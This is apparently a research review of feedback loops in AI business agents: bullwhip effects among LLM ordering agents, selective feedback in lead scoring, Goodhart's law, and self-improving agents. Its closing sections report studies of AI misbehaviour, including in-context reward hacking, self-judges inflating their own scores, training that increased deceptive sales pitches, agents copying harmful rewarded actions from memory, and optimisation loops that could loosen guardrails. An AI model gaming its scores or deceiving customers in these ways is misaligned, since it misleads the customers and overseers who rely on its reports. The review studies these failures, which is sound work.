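A conventional formula that subtracts goods in transit did not show a statistically significant bullwhip effect, though it may have had a small one that the test missed. The formula uses a moving average, which amplifies changes according to Chen and colleagues' result, but it also limits each order to the firm's capacity. Still, the comparison suggests that a company should let software subtract goods in transit.

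Better models help mainly when every firm has them. Jiang and colleagues placed one stronger reasoning model, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, in a chain of weaker ones. As wholesaler, distributor or factory, the stronger model lowered its own costs but raised those of the whole chain. They attribute this to the stronger agent responding more forcefully to orders that were already distorted. A stronger retailer, which could see real customer demand, brought moderate gains.

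When all four agents were strong, the cost of the chain fell from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 with GPT. But a company that upgrades only its own agent could save money while its suppliers and customers pay more.

### What made the agents more reliable

Long and colleagues found two remedies that worked well for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game: a budget cap, and additional training that pooled the experience of all four positions.

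| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Pooled training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Capping each agent's spending at twice the total customer demand reduced the mean cost by 22 per cent and the highest cost by 45 per cent. The agents followed the same ordering rule as before, but they could no longer respond to running out of stock by placing a very large order.

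In 20-week games, a budget cap saved 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. Qwen-3 4B's two results may differ because the games were different lengths. Its orders spread further apart in later weeks, and a cap mostly affects extreme orders. The cap was also easy to set in the test because the experimenters knew customers would buy 184 cases over 25 weeks. A company has to set its cap from a forecast, and a cap that is too low would block orders it needs.

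Long and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. The model plays a group of games, and the method makes decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than the group's average, and less likely otherwise. The training games used randomly generated demand, while the test used the standard step from 4 to 8, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right orders. After training, no order exceeded 100 cases, even without a cap.

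The four agents were copies of one model, which was trained on the pooled experience of the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. During the test, each copy saw only its own firm's information. The researchers tried rewards based on the cost of the whole chain and on each firm's own cost. The model did best when it learned from all four positions and each order was judged by the costs of the firm that placed it, from that week to the end of the game.

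When Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on its own firm's costs and experience, the supply chain performed worse than with no training. They attribute this to the loss of information about the whole system. But the best pooled version also used local rewards, so the separate models more likely did worse because each had learned from only one position. Each would also have seen only a quarter as many decisions per game, so a shortage of data may explain part of the result.

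This matters because a retailer rarely knows its suppliers' costs. It could train a model in a simulator and have that model play all four firms, as Long and colleagues did. But its real suppliers would use other models or human buyers, while the test used trained copies of the model in every position.

Changing the prompt was much less dependable. Long and colleagues replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with one to minimise a weighted average of storage and backlog costs. This cut the cost by 44 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older model. They describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but their detailed results show cost increases of 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for the Qwen model.

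### When shared information helps

Chen and colleagues' formula predicts that sharing customer sales data will reduce the bullwhip effect, and the agents' results are consistent with this. When Long and colleagues added an orchestrator that told every agent what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

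More information didn't always improve results further. With five weeks of sales and an analysis of their volatility, GPT-4o mini's saving rose to 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's sales alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted these models. They also report that information about stocks and goods on order gave little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

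Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for information about stocks. When each agent could see the stock and unfilled orders of all four firms, order variance fell for every model tested. With the strongest models in all positions, the chain's cost fell from 487 to 407 for DeepSeek and from 567 to 412 for GPT.

The two studies used different models and demand patterns, either of which could explain the disagreement. The prompts are another possible reason. Jiang and colleagues told only the agents with shared information to "make globally optimal decisions", so some of the improvement may have come from the instruction. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a group with the instruction but no shared data.

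An agent's attitude to risk also affects what it does with the information. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, compared agents that tried to avoid shortages, agents that kept little stock and accepted shortages, and agents that balanced the two. In one condition, each agent could also see the stock, unfilled orders and delivery times of its immediate supplier. The figures are the ratios by which the variance grew:

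| Agents' attitude to risk | Firm | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shortages | Retailer | 6.08 | 4.80 |
| Avoid shortages | Factory | 54,216 | 378 |
| Balanced | Retailer | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Balanced | Factory | 109 | 6.3 |
| Accept shortages | Retailer | 1.46 | 2.38 |
| Accept shortages | Factory | 246 | 112 |

Customers in this game bought at most 8 units a period. If the ratio of 54,216 is relative to their demand, the factory's orders had a standard deviation of about 600 units. By far the most extreme orders came from agents told to avoid running out, an instruction that would seem prudent to any single buyer. Shared information made these orders far less variable, but the factory's orders still varied much more than they did with balanced agents that lacked shared information.

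For agents that accepted shortages, sharing made orders more variable at the retailer and wholesaler but less variable at the factory. A retailer judging the system by its own orders would conclude that sharing had failed, while the factory would want to keep it.

None of this removes the part of the bullwhip effect that comes from the agents' own decisions. In the game where customers always buy 4 cases, for example, reporting customer purchases to the agents would show them no variation in demand.

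### Are the agents better than people?

In this game, Long and colleagues compared their agents with teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Their best configuration, which combined a budget cap with shared sales data, cost 80 per cent less than the average student team over 20 weeks. The paper gives the model as Qwen-3 4B in the text but as Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results.

The mean is a poor summary of the students' results, however. The 11 teams in the 20-week comparison had costs ranging from 696 to 8,785, with a mean of 3,207 and a median of 1,735. The best agents' cost of 652 was still about 62 per cent below the median, and slightly below that of the best student team. GPT-5 mini without any remedy had a cost of 2,142, about a third below the mean but above the median.

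The 25-week comparison includes only six teams. Long and colleagues report the teams' mean cost as 6,739, but the individual results average about 6,239. The teams' median cost is 3,528, below the mean costs of both GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison has the same feature. The mean order variance was 39 for the weaker DeepSeek model and 58 for the weaker GPT model, against 8,434 and 1,148 in two groups of people. The medians were much closer, at 18.7 and 23.1 for the agents and 20.5 and 30.9 for the people. The agents' main advantage was having fewer disasters, rather than ordering better every week. For a company, avoiding a disastrous season may be worth more than a small improvement in an ordinary one.

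### What the game leaves out

The standard Beer Game has one product and one supplier for each firm, with no sales promotions and no competition among buyers for a scarce product. It therefore leaves out several practices that Lee and colleagues blamed for the bullwhip effect, and agents in a real supply chain might encourage those practices. For instance, two buyers' agents could each inflate their orders because they expect a supplier to ration its goods.

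Real companies also have protections that the game lacks. A human buyer would probably question an order for 100 cases when customers buy 8, and established planning software already tracks deliveries. The game's omissions bias its results in opposite directions, so nobody can convert an 80 per cent saving in the game, or a 26 per cent coefficient of variation, into a forecast for a supermarket.

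A 25-week game is also too short to show whether the differences between runs eventually stop growing. In Long and colleagues' simplified model, the variance at a given firm never falls from one week to the next, but this is consistent with the variance either growing steadily or leveling off.

A company can't observe agent bullwhip directly, because each week happens only once. It could give its agent the same week's records 30 times and compare the proposed orders. This would measure how consistent the agent is, but not how suppliers would respond. Researchers can examine the purchasing and sales records of ordinary companies, as Bray and Mendelson (2012) did for 4,689 public US companies in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*. There seems to be no comparable study of companies whose agents place the orders.

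## How do lead-finding agents mislead themselves with their own results?

A lead-scoring agent gets much less feedback than a purchasing agent, which eventually gets a record of every order it placed. A company often learns whether a lead would buy only if somebody follows up. This is selective feedback, in which the agent's own choices determine which outcomes it can learn from. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires.

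Selective feedback lets an agent correct scores that are too high but not scores that are too low. If the agent overrates a group of leads, sellers call them, few buy, and the score falls. Nobody calls a group it underrates, so that score stays low. For example, an agent might drop any group that produces no sale in its first 20 calls. A group in which 5 per cent of calls lead to a sale would be dropped 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and the agent would get no further results to reveal the mistake.

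Old sales records have the same gaps, so they can't show whether a new scoring model is right about the leads that sellers ignored. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had this problem when it compared screening algorithms on a firm's past job applications. If an algorithm picked someone the firm had never interviewed, there was no interview result to check.

### Two segments competing for calls

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied selective feedback in software that decides where police patrol. Officers discover crime only where they go, and the software uses those discoveries to choose the next patrols. The paper models this as an urn of coloured balls.

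An urn holds one ball for each past sale, with one colour for customer segment A and another for segment B. Before each call, the agent draws a ball at random, calls a lead from that ball's segment and puts the ball back. If the lead buys, the agent adds another ball of the same colour. A segment's chance of getting the next call therefore equals its share of past sales.

Suppose the urn starts with 6 sales from A and 4 from B, and both segments buy at the same rate. A gets 60 per cent of the calls, so on average it brings 60 per cent of the new sales, and the split has no tendency to return to even. A's share varies within each run before it settles, and its final value follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x⁵(1 − x)³. In about a quarter of runs, B ends up with more than half. So the agent's final view of two identical segments depends on its first ten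 sales and on chance soon afterwards. Starting with 60 and 40 sales reduces the variation between runs but still favours A, whose final share is then usually between 50 and 70 per cent.

If A buys at 5 per cent and B at 4, A's share eventually approaches 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues show that any difference in rates has this effect. This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 60 sales for A and 40 for B, then, ignoring chance, it takes about 14,600 calls for A's share to rise from 60 to 70 per cent, and about 156,000 calls from the start for it to reach 79 per cent.

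The drift is much faster if an agent divides each month's calls according to last month's sales alone. The ratio of A's calls to B's then grows by a factor of 5/4 every month, and A's share goes from 60 to 90 per cent in eight months. A scoring model that retrains on a company's latest leads may behave more like this, depending on how far back its records go.

Giving every call to A isn't necessarily a mistake. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols in proportion to crime, but a sales team with plenty of A leads and equal order values should call only A. However, if B's rate later rose to 8 per cent, the agent wouldn't notice, because it would have almost stopped calling B. The urn model is also cruder than a good scoring model, which would estimate sales per call instead of counting sales. Estimating the rate removes the simplest form of the error, but it doesn't help with a segment that gets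 no calls.

Sales to customers who buy without a call weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues treat crimes reported by residents in the same way, because these enter the records wherever the officers are. If segment A also produced unprompted sales at a rate of 5 per cent and the other segment at 4 per cent, and the agent gave both kinds of sale equal weight, the paper's formula would put A's final share at 58.3 per cent. The correct share is 5/9, or 55.6 per cent, so most of the distortion disappears.

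The paper's remedy is to discount records from places that get many visits. If A gets 90 per cent of the calls, each of its sales counts for 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each of B's counts for 10. This doesn't reduce sales. But a few sales from B would then dominate the estimate, and weighting can't correct the estimate if B gets no calls.

### More forms, fewer customers

In the next loop, a bidding agent spends the advertising budget to get as many completed forms as possible, and a qualifying agent decides which forms a seller should follow up on.

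| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Completed forms | 500 | 200 |
| Share that qualify | 2% | 20% |
| Qualified leads | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per form | $20 | $50 |
| Cost per qualified lead | $1,000 | $250 |

If the company has been spending its $10,000 on source B, the bidding agent will move the money to source A. The number of forms will rise from 200 to 500, but the number of qualified leads will fall from 40 to 10.

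Sending the qualifying agent's verdicts back to the bidding agent fixes the problem if the verdicts are accurate enough. Suppose the qualifying agent passes every good lead but also a fraction f of the bad ones. Source A then yields 10 + 490f "qualified" leads and source B yields 40 + 160f. Once f exceeds 30/330, or about 9 per cent, A looks better again. At 10 per cent, the bidding agent receives 59 "qualified" leads from A and 56 from B, although only 10 and 40 are good.

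A quota would make this worse. If the qualifying agent has to fill 40 meetings a month, it can do so with good leads as long as the money goes to B. After the money moves to A, the agent has to pass 30 bad leads to meet the quota. The company's dashboard would show more forms and the same number of meetings, and the sellers would be the first to notice the problem.

### What the advertising platforms react to

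Google's automated bidding can aim for qualified leads instead of completed forms. Google defines a qualified lead as one that the advertiser has vetted in its own customer database. The bidding therefore relies on the advertiser's judgement, which may come from its qualifying agent.

Meta's system works the same way. Leads go from its forms to the advertiser's database, and the advertiser sends later sales events back to Meta. Meta's *Conversions API for CRM Integration* says only that this "may yield higher quality leads". Click Here Digital's *Meta's Shift to Lead Optimization & What it Means For Your Business* reports a 15 per cent lower cost per quality lead, but that figure comes from Meta, which sells the advertisements.

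*Google Ads in the AI Era*, by the marketing agency Overdrive Interactive, warns that bidding based only on form submissions will find "the easiest people to convert, even if sales would never take the meeting". That's plausible and agrees with the arithmetic above, but the agency offers no measurements.

Broken measurement can also start a loop. A conversion tag is code on a web page that reports when a visitor has done what the advertiser wanted. According to Google's *Demand Gen campaign performance fluctuations*, a sudden drop or increase in the tag's reports can reduce how often the advertisements appear and how much the campaign spends. A website update that disables the tag could therefore look like a loss of customers and lead to a cut in advertising, which would then drive customers down.

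Late results cause a distortion that is harder to notice. Google's *Display campaign performance fluctuations* notes that a conversion can appear up to 90 days after the click. For example, two sources might each cost $10,000 a month and bring 20 sales. Customers from one buy on the day they click, while purchases from the other are spread evenly over the 90 days after the click. At the end of the first month, the records show all 20 sales from the fast source but only about 3 from the slow one. The slow source appears to cost about $3,000 a sale instead of $500, and an agent that works from the raw figures would cut it. Google provides estimates of the delay, but they help only if the outside agent that moves the budget uses them.

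Optimising for actual sales would avoid the proxy, but many companies sell too slowly or too rarely to do this. Meta's *Conversions API FAQ*, updated in March 2026, recommends a target stage that between 1 and 40 per cent of leads reach, and that they reach within 28 days. If one in ten qualified leads buys, source B brings 4 sales for $10,000 and source A brings 1, which is 0.2 per cent of its forms and below Meta's minimum. Google's advice to choose a goal with at least 15 results in 30 days would rule out sales as the goal for both sources at that budget. The company would have to optimise for qualified leads instead, and so rely on the agent that judges them.

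### When retraining settles

Even if a scoring agent receives every outcome, its scores may have helped to cause them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper asks when repeated retraining settles under these conditions. The retraining rule is

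θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Z for a case with its outcome. D(θₜ) is the distribution of cases that results from using model θₜ, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Each new model is thus the best fit to the data that its predecessor helped to produce. The models converge on a single stable one if

ε < γ/β

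The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The minimum upward curvature of the loss is γ, so a larger γ means the data pin down the best model more firmly. The ratio εβ/γ is an upper bound on the loop gain, so the condition keeps the gain below 1.

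A stable model can still be misleading, as a version of the paper's coin-toss example shows. Say that two equally large groups of leads accept a meeting 60 and 40 per cent of the time if sellers treat them alike. The model predicts 50 per cent plus θ for the first group and 50 per cent minus θ for the second. Sellers try harder with the higher-scoring group and neglect the other, which moves the true rates a further 0.3θ apart in each direction. Retraining then gives

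θₜ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.3θₜ

and θ settles at 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. The model now predicts 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, and its predictions are correct. But the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to almost 29, the sellers' response to the scores accounts for the difference, and the total number of meetings hasn't changed. Comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal nothing wrong.

Retraining may also never settle. In another of the paper's examples, outcomes flip when a score passes a threshold. In sales, this could happen with a segment that buys when left alone but stops buying when a high score leads to many calls. The lost sales cause the retrained model to score the segment low, the calls stop, and the segment buys again. The next retraining raises the score, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Lead scoring is prone to such sharp changes because sellers often call everyone above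 a cut-off and nobody below it.

The condition also assumes that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks when the loss is a function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore places its conditions on the model's predictions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. That fits with the urn, where a longer memory slowed the drift, but old records may describe customers who have since changed.

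Selective feedback undermines the guarantee altogether. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the correct one as the allowed parameters permit, even if nobody reacts to the model. Their remedy assigns each rejected case a range for its chance of a good outcome and trains against the worst value in that range. In simulated lending, it performed almost as well as training on every outcome. But somebody has to supply the range, and without any knowledge of those chances it runs from 0 to 100 per cent, which leaves only a loose guarantee.

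### A scoring loop in a real sales department

The best field evidence suggests that retraining a lead-scoring model on its own results helps rather than misleads it, at least over a few months. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 160-day test at an unnamed Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, which randomly assigned 280 sales specialists in two provinces to one of two scoring models. The models started out identical, but one was retrained every month on the results of its own rankings and the other never changed. Specialists with the retrained model made 4.7 per cent more conversions in one province and 8.7 per cent more in the other.

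The test counted conversions, not the model's own scores, so a model that only reinforced its own earlier predictions would not have won. The company also avoided the worst of selective feedback because it recorded conversions from lower-ranked leads too. In an earlier period, the top-ranked tenth of leads produced 44 per cent of the conversions within seven days, so more than half came from leads lower down the list.

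The evidence that the loop caused the gain is weaker. In the first province, the difference was 96 conversions on a base of about 2,000. Zhang's weekly test gives p = 0.047, but if conversions were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. In the second province, the retrained group was already 12.5 per cent ahead in January. The experiment began on 26 December and each update waits 30 days for outcomes, so if the first update used results from the experiment, the two models were identical for most of that month.

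Zhang also argues that the advantage compounds, but reports the same offline accuracy after one round of retraining as after four. The retrained model had a new training objective as well as new data. With only the new data, 6.61 per cent of its top 10,000 leads converted, compared with 6.37 per cent for the original model and 7.56 per cent for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new objective.

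That objective contains a possible trap. With r for the model's earlier ranking of a lead and τ for the days until it converted, each conversion earns a reward of

(1/log₂(r + 1)) × (1 − τ/30)

A conversion from rank 1 counts about ten times as much as one from rank 1,000. Zhang reasons that sellers concentrate on the top of the list, and including the ranking improved offline accuracy. But a low-ranked lead that buys is evidence that the model was wrong, and this rule gives that evidence the least weight. Ensign and colleagues' correction would give it more weight than a conversion from the top of the list. Five months may be too short to show whether the rule narrows the search. Zhang, who works for the carmaker Li Auto, acknowledges that conversions reflect the sellers' effort as well as the customer's interest, and leaves exploration to future work.

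### Thin evidence on outreach

The largest trial of a sales agent was run by its vendor. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different treatments, including the company's agent, Javo, and no agent. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.1 to 14.9. Tannenbaum runs the company, many of the sites came through his client network, and he does not claim that the study was registered or its statistics independently reviewed. The company also froze the model before the trial, so the trial did not test an agent that learns from its own sales and might, for instance, learn to deceive.

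Figures for cold emails are less reliable. Digital Applied's *AI SDR Real Performance* (2026) reports reply rates of 4.1 per cent for AI-written emails and 5.2 per cent for human ones, with 8 per cent of the AI emails and 3 per cent of the human ones flagged as spam. Something Inc., another agency, points out that these are aggregated data, not results from a controlled experiment. *AI vs Human Cold Emails*, from the software vendor Saleshandy, gives the same 4.1 per cent for AI but 10.4 per cent for people. Because the two sources differ by a factor of two on the reply rate for human-written emails, neither can support a budget decision.

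If the spam figures are roughly right, there may be another loop. An agent that responds to a falling reply rate by sending more emails would collect more spam flags, mail providers would filter more of its messages, and its reply rate would fall further. Replies are also an unreliable measure of interest once recipients use agents to write them.

Existing academic trials cover only related questions. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026), in *Playful AI in Professional Email*, had 121 employees send 16,880 work emails with and without AI rewriting, and found that the rewriting had no direct effect on open or reply rates. Chicago Booth describes three randomised trials at a wine seller with 27,500 subscribers, where AI-written and human-written marketing emails both raised purchases, but the AI-written ones cost a fraction as much. The recipients were colleagues, business contacts or existing customers,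 and none of these experiments let an agent choose whom to contact next.

The evidence on agents that qualify incoming leads is mostly anecdotal. *Vercel's AI Sales Agent* (Tunguz, 2025), an investor's blog post, reports that the software company Vercel cut a team of ten to one while conversion rates stayed flat. Without a control group, nobody can tell what the ten would have achieved. Nobody seems to have published a field trial that tests selective feedback directly, by calling a random sample of the leads an AI agent rejected.

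### What it costs to check

That test needs a holdout, a randomly chosen set of leads that sellers call regardless of their scores. Suppose the agent's chosen leads buy 5 per cent of the time and random leads 1 per cent. If a team reserves 100 of its 1,000 monthly calls for random leads, it can expect 46 sales a month instead of 50. The team would also learn slowly, because 100 random calls yield only about one sale.

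Large errors take less testing to find than small ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference between a segment that buys at 5 per cent and one that buys at 4, a company needs about 6,700 calls to each. It would lose about 67 sales by making half of those calls to the weaker segment. A few dozen forms from each source are enough to distinguish the 2 and 20 per cent rates in the advertising example. A $1,000 test of source A would buy 50 forms and lose the company three qualified leads. A small test can therefore catch the most expensive mistakes, and a company can reasonably ignore many of the others.

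Exploration means trying options that currently look worse in order to learn about them. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) warns that exploring only at the start brings many bad cases at once, so it explores a little in every round. In the two-segment example, always sending 10 per cent of calls to B loses one sale per 1,000 calls. If B's rate later doubled to 8 per cent, the 100 calls to B in every 1,000 would bring about eight sales instead of four, and the change would be easy to see after a few months.

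An agent can explore without choosing at random, by giving unfamiliar options a generous starting score. The app store in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) does this for new advertisers, so that they win some auctions and reveal their true quality. In six months, 80 per cent of the new advertisers the study tracked had their advertisements shown at least 100 times. A lead-scoring agent could treat unfamiliar kinds of customer the same way. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) tested random exploration for agents based on language models, using a system that decides which agent calls are worth making. The system's predictions tended to improve as it made more of the calls it would otherwise have skipped. But every extra call costs money, and the results for similar exploration rates weren't clearly different.

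A different holdout group gets no outreach, which shows how many leads would have bought anyway. If an agent raises revenue by 10 per cent, as Tannenbaum reports, withholding it from a fifth of visitors loses about 1.8 per cent of the revenue the company would earn by using it for everyone. If the agent adds nothing, the holdout loses no revenue and saves the company the price of the agent.

Later-stage outcomes correct the proxy loop, but their main drawback is delay. While a company waits 30 or 90 days for sales, its agent keeps spending money on the old target. Using intermediate stages shortens the wait. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (2026) trains a model for car sales to rank leads who took a test drive first, then those who visited a showroom, then those who only had a phone call. But a test drive is still a proxy, and an agent could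 bring in people who enjoy driving new cars but don't intend to buy one. The company would have to keep comparing test drives with sales for each source of leads.

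## What happens when agents keep improving themselves against a score?

The lead-scoring models above learn only through retraining. An agent built on a language model can change faster, because its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its saved notes and the software around it, all of which it can alter without changing the model's weights.

### Improving without retraining

Suppose a company tells an outreach agent to raise its reply rate. The agent can create a feedback loop in several ways. It can rewrite its own prompt based on which emails got replies. It can save a note, such as "finance directors reply to questions about cost", and read it before writing the next email. It can write ten versions of an email and send the one another agent rates highest. It can move its budget to whichever list of contacts produced the most replies.

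Researchers have automated several of these steps. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes GEPA, which refines prompts using records of an agent's actions and their results, and AFlow, which searches for better ways to arrange the steps in a workflow. A third system, Meta-Harness, edits the code around the model. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) proposes software that makes such changes in a running system whenever its confidence is high. The software may switch models, replace tools and update guardrails, so the process that optimizes for the score could also loosen the guardrails.

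*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) points out that each retry runs the whole workflow again, though only a small part may need correcting. An agent can criticise and revise its own work without training or labelled answers, but then nothing outside the system confirms that the revision is better.

### How a score comes apart from the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

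Regressional Goodhart can arise from chance alone. A measured score M is the true quality G plus some error, so an agent that picks the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose it tries 20 subject lines on 200 prospects each, and all 20 have a true reply rate of 5 per cent. On average, the winner will show a rate of about 8 per cent, and the agent will record a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. If it then tests new lines against that 8 per cent, a line with a true rate of 6 per cent will fail to beat it about nine times out of ten.

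*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, because statistics offers a correction. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate pulls each score back towards the average μ:

E[G | M] = μ + (σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²)) × (M − μ)

Here σ_G is the standard deviation of true quality and σ is the standard deviation of the test's error. If true reply rates average 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and σ is about 1.5 points, a measured rate of 8 per cent suggests a true rate of about 5.9 per cent.

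Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. A supplier that quotes 5 per cent less than its rivals may well be more efficient, while one that quotes 60 per cent less has probably left something out. *Embedded Agency* warns that this kind of failure often comes with little notice.

How widely an agent searches therefore affects the result. Suppose one quote in 1,000 has a misplaced decimal point that makes the price a tenth of what it should be. An agent that picks the cheapest of five quotes will pick a mistake 0.5 per cent of the time, but with 5,000 quotes it will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common such extreme gaps are between score and goal. They call the effect weak when over-optimising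 is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. In this example, the effect is weak if the mistakes come from average suppliers and strong if they come from careless ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that earlier proofs compare extreme errors with extreme values of the goal. The wider search would still help if real bargains of that size were as common as typing errors.

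In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own action breaks the link between the score and the goal. People who book a product demonstration often buy, because they were already interested. An agent that offers a gift card for each booking will get more bookings, but the extra ones will come from people who want gift cards.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with different goals exploits the score. If a buying agent ranks suppliers by punctuality, a supplier can quote ten days for a delivery that takes six. This gives it a perfect punctuality record without getting the goods there any sooner.

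### Feedback within the context

A model's context is the text it reads before it answers. If that text includes feedback on earlier attempts, the model can learn to raise a score at the expense of the intended result, even though nobody trained it to. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) is an early account of the problem and describes two forms of it. In output refinement, the model keeps revising one piece of work, such as an email. In one of the paper's experiments, a model repeatedly revised tweets to win more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets also became more toxic. In policy refinement, the feedback changes how the model chooses its actions. For example, a buying agent whose large order exceeds a spending limit might start splitting its orders.

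Toxicity was a side effect there, since the score measured only engagement. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) asked whether a score can fail even at what it is supposed to measure. One model acted as both author and judge, taking 23 college application essays through five rounds of feedback and rewriting. Hired readers graded the essays by the same written criteria. When the model was GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round.

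The model graded essays reasonably well when it didn't see the earlier discussion. A second copy of the judge, shown one essay at a time, gave scores close to the readers'. The gap between the original judge's scores and the readers' was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. This suggests that an agent judging sales emails should see the finished email without the conversation that produced it. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, but both models are old, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models.

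### Training on what customers prefer

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of pressure on sales pitches, this time by changing the models' weights. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 Amazon electronics products, based on the product descriptions. Twenty customers with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the two pitches. One method trained the model on the winning pitches, and the other also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, while GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

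| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The "sales" are choices by simulated customers, and the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise means about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama model three times, the counts ranged from 18 to 26, so a rise of that size could be measurement noise. Qwen's relative increases were larger but came with almost no gain in sales, so they are hard to describe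 as a side effect of selling more.

The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts, and misrepresentation again rose in all four combinations of model and method. The largest increase was for Llama, whose misleading pitches rose from about 25 to 37 while it won 57 per cent of the choices.

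Training may have rewarded invented details because the simulated customers read only the pitches and had no product description to check them against. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention that material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this test measured appeal, not accuracy. Real customers can return a product that doesn't match the pitch, and a score that included returns would penalise the invention. El and Zou also ran only one pass of training, so their experiment shows that training can increase deception, not that deception keeps growing with more training.

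### Learning the wrong lesson from experience

Saved memories can mislead an agent more abruptly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes in an unintended and possibly harmful direction. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows.

For one memory test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. Across seven models, the agent repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the customer or the company, in an average of 72 per cent of cases. This never happened when the models had no memory. The test shows how readily models copy a misleading record, but because the researchers wrote the histories, it doesn't show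 how often a business would produce one.

In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly worsened after one undeserved refund earned a high rating. A company that ran a 50-round trial would have seen nothing wrong. Models that retrained on their own data declined more gradually, so regular tests would have been more likely to catch the problem early.

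Shao and colleagues then told the agents to treat memories as reference material and decide each case independently. This one added instruction usefully reduced the share of harmful responses in the 40 cases from 72 per cent to 51 per cent, though about half were still harmful.

Tools that an agent writes for itself can carry an error into a new setting. In one example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in the ages and postcodes that could identify a patient. In 25 tests with each of eight models, another model rated a median of about two-thirds of the reuses as unsafe.

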